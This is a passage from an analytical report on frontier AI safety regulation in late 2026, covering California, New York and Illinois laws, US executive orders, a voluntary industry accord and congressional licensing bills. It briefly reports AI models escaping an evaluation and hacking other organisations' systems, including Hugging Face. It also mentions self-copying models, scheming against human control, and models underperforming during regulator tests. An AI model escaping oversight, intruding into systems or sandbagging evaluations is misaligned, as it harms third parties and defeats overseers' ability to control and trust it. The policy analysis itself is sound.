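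Letting a company choose and pay its own auditor is also a familiar weakness. An auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. Publication limits the problem somewhat, since outsiders can compare the reports and the auditors' stated methods.

| State | In force | Who receives reports | Who enforces | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
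| California (SB 53) | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois (SB 315) | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Attorney general | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

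Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* is the source for the Illinois penalties. All three states also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, with a shorter deadline in New York and Illinois than in California.

### The first year of SB 53

Only California's law has been in force long enough to have a record, and little of that record is public. SB 53 requires each large developer to post its framework on its own website but creates no central register, so the law provides no official list of who has complied. The first official reports are due from January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will report on incidents and the attorney general on whistleblowers, both using anonymised and aggregated information.

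The attorney general does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53 by early December 2026. Developers could have kept their promises, or they could have broken them without anyone outside the companies knowing. The attorney general could also be conducting an investigation that has not been made public, since the law does not require an announcement.

Much of the outside review covers frameworks that companies published voluntarily before SB 53 applied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Many describe similar methods, such as modelling threats and testing for dangerous abilities. They differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they require tests and how much margin they leave before a threshold. Some commit the developer to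 deleting a dangerous model's weights, while others commit it only to pausing development. During 2025, before SB 53 took effect, several companies added sections on manipulation and on models that copy themselves, so the law is not responsible for all the improvements.

The fullest review of SB 53 itself is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It defends the law as a way to gather evidence about risks before legislators commit to stricter rules. It also concludes that California needs better capacity to evaluate models, must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and still has to settle how detailed a framework should be. These criticisms carry some weight because they come from people sympathetic to the law. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the group whose report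 inspired SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic.

The most public test of SB 53 came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the episode and that Wiener considered this a mistake. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*) and wanted it "amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This is poor evidence that disclosure works, because OpenAI changed its position after an incident that the disclosure law did not cover.

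### Whether published promises change conduct

The case for disclosure starts with how much more developers know about their models than any state agency does. The Assembly committee, drawing on the California report, compared developers with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. If developers must publish their risk assessments, others can act on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the examples of regulators looking for gaps in the law, investors judging their exposure, and companies that build products on a model and may inherit its risks. All of them can compare developers and put pressure on the weakest.

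Liability is meant to make companies keep their safety promises. Before SB 53, a company that skipped a promised test to meet a launch date risked mainly its reputation. Now it also risks a lawsuit, and its safety staff can cite a legal duty when they argue for a delay. A company that changes its promise must publicly explain why.

A company can comply fully even if its framework is weak. Suppose two developers' models both turn out to give substantial help to someone making a pathogen. One developer has promised not to release such a model, while the other has promised only to "consider additional safeguards". If both release their models, the first faces a penalty, but the second has complied as long as it considered more safeguards and did not mislead anyone about the risk. SB 1047 would have required both to defend the release itself.

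Liability may encourage vagueness, because a precise promise is easier to break. A company that has promised to delete a dangerous model's weights has more legal exposure than a competitor that has promised only a pause, so its lawyers have a reason to recommend softer wording at the next annual review. Defenders of disclosure can answer that the company would have to publish and justify the change, and that journalists and rivals would notice. That deters a famous company from obviously weakening its commitments, but it does much less about a framework that was vague from the start.

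Developers may also break their promises without being caught. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving California dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. From 2028, Illinois's audits will address much of this objection, though not the problem of weak promises. They will also help Californians if the developer follows the same framework in both states.

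The penalties are small as well. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it, and trivial for the leading developers. The state could penalize several violations separately, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but the fine alone would not deter a company that stood to gain hundreds of millions of dollars from an early release.

SB 1047's standard of "reasonable care" was vague, and developers would have complained, as they do about the EU's rules, that they could not know in advance what was enough. The bill would also have required courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of its competitors, so if the whole industry had been lax, a lax company might have looked reasonable. Still, a court could have found against a company whose precautions were plainly inadequate, whereas under SB 53 the attorney general must find a broken promise, a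 misleading statement or a missing document to bring a case.

Disclosure therefore does more to hold careful companies to their commitments than to make careless ones more careful. New York has the best chance of changing that without a new statute, because it requires a detailed framework and its office can make rules, a power Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad. If the office required measurable thresholds, for example, a promise to "consider" safeguards might no longer be enough. Developers could challenge such a rule by arguing that it sets safety standards the legislature had left to them.

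## The US presidency: executive orders and voluntary commitments

California, New York and Illinois have imposed duties on frontier developers by statute. Congress has passed no such statute, so presidents have relied on executive orders and voluntary commitments from companies.

An executive order cannot bind a private company by itself. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by order, because Congress had not given him that power. A president who wants to bind companies must therefore rely on a statute that already grants the power and tell the responsible agency to use it.

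Two statutes matter most for executive orders on frontier models. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government demand information from companies for national defence. Export control law lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, and sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Any later president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office.

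### The 2023 order and its revocation

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised President Joe Biden's White House that they would test their models before release and let outside experts take part. Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made part of this mandatory under the Defense Production Act. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted, and to models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations.

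Companies above these thresholds had to tell the Commerce Department about their current and planned training runs, how they protected their model weights, and how their models had performed in adversarial tests. Under the Act, wilfully withholding required information is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) described Biden's approach as voluntary, which is true of the July promises but not of this reporting duty.

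The duty was still narrow, because a company had to report an alarming test result but did not have to act on it before releasing the model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the regulation when Biden left office. Critics objected that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure wartime supplies rather than to supervise software.

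Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. Three days later he told his advisers to write a new plan. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July, listed more than 90 actions for federal agencies, most of them meant to speed up AI development, construction and exports. It called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, largely through the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, but it placed no duties on developers. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, directed against state AI laws.

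### The order of 2 June 2026

The administration changed course after Anthropic built Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. According to Cameron, Mythos helped inspire a draft order on AI safety, which Trump backed away from before signing a revised version on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft provided for 90 days of government access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The final order set the period at 30 days and gave the Commerce Secretary a consulting role.

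The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* covers models based on their cybersecurity capabilities, regardless of training compute. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, helps run classified tests of these capabilities, and its director decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can calculate in advance whether a model will meet California's threshold, but they have to ask whether the order will cover it.

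The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer may also work with the government to choose these partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can repair their defences. Many accounts describe the 30 days as a wait before general release, but the text sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public gets it.

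All of this is voluntary. Tech Policy Press, in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, pointed out that both the draft and the final text ruled out an "FDA for AI". Some officials had earlier used that phrase for the plan, comparing it to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before sale. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) likewise reported that the government had gained no authority to approve or block a launch.

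The order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a licensing or preclearance requirement. This is weaker than a prohibition on mandatory licensing, which is how the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it in *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). A later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, so the Commerce Department kept its export controls, and it used them less than two weeks later.

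### How the voluntary review worked in practice

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. By 13 June it had taken both offline to comply with a government directive to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026). The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too, probably because an online service cannot easily verify each user's nationality.

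The administration blamed Anthropic's conduct as well as its models. A senior official said the company's "recklessness" in responding to the weaknesses had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June, after a review in which Anthropic worked with the government (Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

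While Anthropic's models were still offline, the government approached OpenAI about its next model, GPT-5.6. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, wanted OpenAI to give the model to a short list of trusted partners first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. OpenAI could have refused the request, but the Commerce Department had just forced a rival's newest products off the market, so refusing would have carried an obvious risk.

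By mid-July the arrangement extended to both Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen who could use their strongest models, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the administration was now making that choice. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

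Both accounts could be accurate. The order provides for the government to help select trusted partners, which the White House could do without formally approving a release. But if only those partners can use a model, whoever controls the list of partners decides how widely it is released.

The administration completed its detailed framework for the reviews in August, according to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Later in September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British government testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

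In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring a license for each advanced model would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". That fairly describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July, when both companies had finished a model and found that the government had a say in who could use it.

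It is less certain as a description of a general system. The known cases involve two developers and one kind of danger, and there is no public evidence that every frontier model since then has needed the government's consent. The legal power behind the system also has gaps. Export controls cannot easily stop an American company from serving customers it knows to be American, and a model that the company's American staff use in-house may never be exported.

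A licensing statute would also normally give companies published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right to challenge it in court. The June order gives developers none of these. Its 30-day limit applies only to the government's early access, and the order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States.

### The September accord

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans surveyed in a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump responded with the one-page September accord. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta,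 Nvidia and xAI. The government's later statements name xAI's parent company, SpaceX, instead. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories, although both had signed the EU's code of practice and the 2023 promises to Biden.

The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" but originally had no dates. The companies and the administration agreed on dates in early December, and Stan (2026) set them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

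| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls on models | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Internal oversight | Form a team to monitor model safety | |
| External audit | Hire an auditor | |
| Board oversight | | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The Straits Times reported that the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That test suits the summer's incidents, in which models did things nobody had asked for, but it is less clearly suited to misuse. If a criminal asks a model to write malicious software and it complies, whether it has worked as intended depends on how clearly its designers decided what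 it should refuse.

The audit commitment also has the biggest gap in its timetable. A company meets the December deadline by hiring an auditor, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The wording on the board committee is even weaker, since a company only has to aim to hold the meeting.

The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord refers to possible future laws, which supports Amodei's view.

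On the same day, Trump signed an executive order directing the federal government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He also asked Congress to put the new term into law. The order is easy to confuse with the accord, which concerns developers' conduct but is not an executive order. The order governs only the wording agencies use and requires nothing of developers.

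### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

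The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

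Before the meeting, the Force's leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". They did not say what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. According to a White House account, participants did not discuss any new laws or rules. A task force created by a president has no power of its own to fine anyone.

Some of its members do have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so it might have a case against a signatory that advertised an audit it had never commissioned. It would have a much weaker case against a company that missed the deadline without claiming otherwise, because the offence is making a false claim.

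### Speed, secrecy and favouritism

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to their speed. The companies accepted deadlines for the accord about nine weeks after signing it. If they meet them, all six will have an outside auditor a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins in January 2028. This comparison somewhat overstates the accord's advantage, because Illinois will require annual audits and a published summary of each, while the companies have so far promised only to hire an auditor.

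Voluntary arrangements are also easier to adjust than statutes. The NSA can change its tests and thresholds whenever models improve, while California's legislature would have to amend a law to replace its training compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a better measure. But the government can also set different terms for different companies without anyone outside knowing.

The most persuasive argument is that the NSA has classified knowledge of software weaknesses and foreign hackers' methods that a civilian regulator may never see, and it could not publish a realistic test without helping attackers. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the June order builds "significant institutional architecture" around such testing even though it is voluntary in form. The NSA's classified knowledge is a good reason to have intelligence agencies test models,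 but a weaker reason to make the testing voluntary, since Congress could require developers to submit their models to the same classified tests.

The main objection to the accord is that a company can break it without penalty. Its defenders might answer that the government showed in June how severely it can punish a developer it no longer trusts, but export controls are a poor tool for enforcing these promises. They restrict the transfer of sensitive technology, and a company that fails to convene its board committee has not transferred anything. The administration could still use the threat informally, but it would then be punishing a broken promise with a power that Congress granted for something else.

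Voluntary arrangements can also end quickly. Biden's reporting duty was based on a statute and still ended within hours of a change of president, and the accord has less legal support. Statutes can be changed too, but more slowly. The EU needed eight months and votes in two institutions to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, which gave opponents time to object in public.

Critics also fear favouritism. In 2025 people who run or invest in AI companies gave some of the biggest individual donations to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, The Straits Times reported. An administration that approves a model's customers one at a time has many opportunities to reward donors. The review framework is secret, but large companies have read it, which adds to their advantage. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework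 is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview.

The record so far does not prove favouritism. OpenAI had to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 despite the Brockmans' donation. However, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic, whose chief executive is unpopular with Trump's supporters, received a directive that took its products offline. The administration attributes the difference to Anthropic's handling of the security flaws. This may be true, but outsiders cannot check because they have not seen the rules the government applies.

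A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework. The administration could release the procedure and the criteria for choosing partners without Congress, while keeping the NSA's tests secret.

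## The US Congress: licensing proposals and the dispute over state laws

Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier models. By 4 December 2026, members had put forward three serious proposals, which Hashim and colleagues compared in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although overriding them had been a central aim of federal AI bills since spring 2025.

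### From a moratorium to a trade

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation but no federal rules to replace the state ones. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Byrd rule limits them to provisions that affect spending or revenue. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to stop regulating AI to receive federal broadband funding, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

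Trump pursued the same aim by executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too onerous. States with such laws could lose some broadband money. The order could not preempt state law, so Trump asked his advisers to draft a federal statute that would. Until Congress passes one, the task force needs another legal ground for each lawsuit, such as a conflict with the Constitution.

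Despite the order, California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later and was still in force in December 2026. New York and Illinois also completed their own laws.

Members of Congress then offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would impose duties on frontier developers and override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, warned that the override could displace all three state frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed,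 but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

The sponsors followed seven weeks later with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, based on the larger draft's rules for frontier models. The think tank FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the bill would take precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. States would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI.

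Senate negotiators were discussing a similar trade in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, they wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, along with an override of state laws. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported that a deal on a bill from the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar still appeared far off. By December, the sponsors of the three leading proposals, including Trahan, had given up on preempting stronger state laws.

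### Licensing and the power to halt

Under licensing, a company may not release a model until a regulator approves it. If the regulator has only a power to halt, the company may release the model unless the regulator judges it too dangerous and orders the company to stop. The difference matters most when the regulator does nothing. Suppose a company finishes a model in March, and a short-staffed regulator reaches no conclusion until June. Licensing would keep the model off the market for those three months even if it is harmless, while a power to halt would let the company sell it during that time even if it is dangerous.

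Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the model best. Without it, a regulator has to build the case for halting a model, and may finish too late. If the company has published the model's weights, an order to withdraw the model cannot recover the copies people have already downloaded.

Critics of licensing object that it delays harmless models along with dangerous ones and favors large companies, which can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. They also worry that officials who must approve each product can reward friendly companies. The government's informal reviews in the summer of 2026 had already raised that concern. A halt power carries some of the same danger, but an official would have to single out a company openly to abuse it.

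OpenAI publicly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, before the federal government turned against regulation. Republicans are now more likely to support halting a model that has already gone wrong than to support licensing. Hashim and Irwin reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue".

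In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed something close to licensing. Their bill would bar developers from putting an advanced system on the market until it met safety criteria set by a testing programme in the Energy Department, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, would test systems for abilities such as self-replication and scheming against human control.

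The senators meant the programme to supply evidence for a permanent system. The stated purpose of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is to provide Congress with "empirical data, lessons, and insights". Within 360 days Congress would receive a detailed recommendation, which could include licensing or a new agency. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a sympathetic analysis from a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, notes that the options for managing superintelligence include nationalisation. The three proposals of late 2026 instead give the job to the Commerce Department, which already runs CAISI.

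### Three proposals compared

The table separates the two versions of the FRONTIER Act because they treat state law differently.

| Proposal | Who tests models or developers | Approval needed before release? | Power to stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (H.R. 9925) | Private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department | No | Suspend development or deployment | Overrides new laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure |
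| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Independent verification organisations | No | Block dangerous models | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Yes | Refuse approval; block dangerous models | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | No, but models must meet federal standards | Block release; emergency orders to halt | Stronger laws survive |

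Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license private inspectors, called independent verification organisations, rather than AI models. The inspectors would assess the largest developers, defined as companies that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. They would judge whether a developer's safety framework and precautions are adequate, which Illinois's auditors do not have to do. A wider group of large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they followed them.

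The bill also gives inspectors a reason to be strict. The under secretary must revoke an inspector's license if models that the inspector verified turn out to lack acceptable protection, unless the inspector identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

The bill's test for what is acceptable is looser. It is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A model expected to speed up the discovery of many medicines might pass even if it had a real chance of helping someone start an epidemic. An inspector would have to weigh one forecast against another, and the developer would probably supply much of the evidence for the benefits. Still, a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk might exclude every frontier model.

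Under the July text, the under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Developers would have at least a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports, so states would keep some role in supervision even where the bill overrode their laws.

Trahan's revised version is the least prescriptive of the three current proposals, according to Hashim and colleagues, and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who introduced the July bill, had not formally joined the new one by early December, though Trahan said they were still talking. The original had six sponsors, three from each party, and its preemption clause may have been one reason they all supported it.

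Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It is the only one of the three with full licensing. He had earlier praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that the law should require them everywhere (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Under the act, the government would decide whether to approve a model, but outside organisations would do the testing. This is a weakness, because a regulator that has never tested a model itself will find it hard to reject their conclusions.

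The draft SAFE AI Act avoids this by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are released or used in-house. The government would depend less on private inspectors but would need many more engineers of its own, and frontier developers pay far better than federal agencies.

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy sponsor the draft, the only one of the three with support from both parties. They published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties for violations and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants to let Utah and other states set their own safeguards.

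Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model broke into another company's servers while working on a routine task, that company could hold the developer responsible even though nobody had asked the model to break in. Hashim and colleagues mention no comparable rule in the other two bills. Unlike a civil penalty, this liability compensates the victim. It also gives developers a reason to prevent harms that no regulator has thought to test for.

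### SAFE's power to limit the pace

The SAFE draft would also let CAISI require a developer to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to its research, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The provision responds to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which in turn build better ones. Checking models one at a time would no longer be enough if each generation arrived faster than people could test it.

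Limits on capability are hard to define. A company could choose tests on which its models improve slowly, or make a model underperform while the regulator was testing it. Inputs such as training compute are easier to measure, but researchers keep getting more capability from the same compute, so a fixed limit would restrain capability less over time. A limit on American developers would not slow foreign ones. Supporters could answer that the draft lets CAISI choose suitable measures and revise them, and that a rough limit may be better than none if the alternative is research that nobody can follow.

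Most of the draft's measures would not apply until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, eight months after Illinois's audits. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem, given the speed of AI development. But the government would need time to hire evaluators and write standards before it could enforce the measures. The EU allowed two years between the AI Act's entry into force in August 2024 and the start of its enforcement powers over models.

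The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost from the start, which would help with dangers that were already obvious. But for the first year and a half, the Secretary might have no evaluators inside the companies to warn of less obvious dangers, and would have to rely on information from developers, whistleblowers and existing voluntary tests.

### The argument for preemption, premise by premise

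Supporters of preemption object first to a patchwork of different state rules. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that such a patchwork has proved "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" for other digital technologies. A developer selling one model nationwide might have to write several reports about the same test, or follow the strictest state's rule everywhere.

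This premise is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. The three state laws are largely alike, and their heaviest duties fall on developers that can afford lawyers. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already found important overlaps between bills in California, New York and Michigan. The remaining differences, such as incident deadlines and Illinois's audit, add some work, and a fourth or fifth state could write incompatible rules. That is a reason to override conflicting rules when they appear, but it does not require Congress to remove the ones that companies can already follow together.

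The next premise is that frontier models are interstate commerce. A company may train a model in one state, run it in a second and sell it in all fifty, so no state can regulate its own share without affecting the others. This is true and gives Congress ample constitutional power to act, but it does not show that Congress should stop the states from acting too. States often regulate products that cross their borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. A supporter of preemption could reply that one state's voters should not set policy for a technology that matters to national security. That is a better argument for federal rules than for overriding state laws, since a federal minimum would also serve national security.

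Preemption also depends on Congress passing adequate rules of its own. The 2025 moratorium included none, and Congress's record since then is poor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September 2026 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Schiff makes the same point about social media, which Congress has still not regulated effectively.

A bill such as the July FRONTIER Act partly meets this objection, because the federal rules and the override would pass together. The question is then whether the federal rules are at least as strong as the state laws they would displace. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies urged senators not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. A draft bill that Anthropic had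 been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October, gave grounds for this concern. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder than before to prevent a dangerous release.

A federal minimum that leaves stronger state laws in place avoids this risk, but companies would have to follow both federal and state rules, which is the main thing supporters of preemption want to avoid. Because so few developers are affected and the state laws are so similar, the extra burden seems small and worth accepting to keep state enforcers in case federal enforcement fails.

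### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. They will then choose the committee chairs, who can demand documents from developers and decide which bills get hearings and votes. Bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts.

Hashim and Irwin reported that, before the election, Democrats feared Republicans would force through their own bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the vote and the handover. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Republicans hold 53 seats until January, so they would need some Democratic support. From January, they could not pass preemption through either house without Democratic votes. The state laws are therefore much safer than they were a year earlier.

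New federal rules are less certain, because Trump can veto any bill, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house. A veto could stop licensing, government evaluators, the new liability rule and limits on the pace of development, even if every Democrat supported them. In June 2026 the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Trump's administration later forced Anthropic's models offline and began helping to choose who could use new ones, so he may object more to a statute governing how he exercises control than to government control itself.

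An emergency power to halt dangerous models has the best chance of becoming law, because it appears in all three proposals, has some Republican support and would leave the decision with a member of Trump's cabinet. Trump could also offer to sign stronger rules in return for preempting state laws, a trade that the three proposals' sponsors have abandoned. A veto would leave the state laws in force and could not stop congressional hearings or subpoenas.

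## South Korea, Japan and China: safety duties, promotion and filing before release

By the time the US Congress had three serious proposals to consider, South Korea, Japan and China all had national AI rules in force, though those rules have little in common. South Korea places safety duties on companies, but the fines for breaching them are very small. Japan's statute mostly gives instructions to the government and sets no penalty for companies that ignore official advice. In China, a company cannot offer a chatbot to the public until a regulator accepts its filing. This gives the Chinese state by far the most control over releases, but officials designed the process mainly to control content.

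### South Korea: three sets of duties in one act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the act supports industry, with provisions on data centres, training data and help for small companies. Its stated purpose combines protecting human rights and dignity with "strengthening national competitiveness" (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). Eichen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* divides the rules for companies into three tracks.

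| Track | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 31) | Generative and high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that a product uses AI; label generated content |
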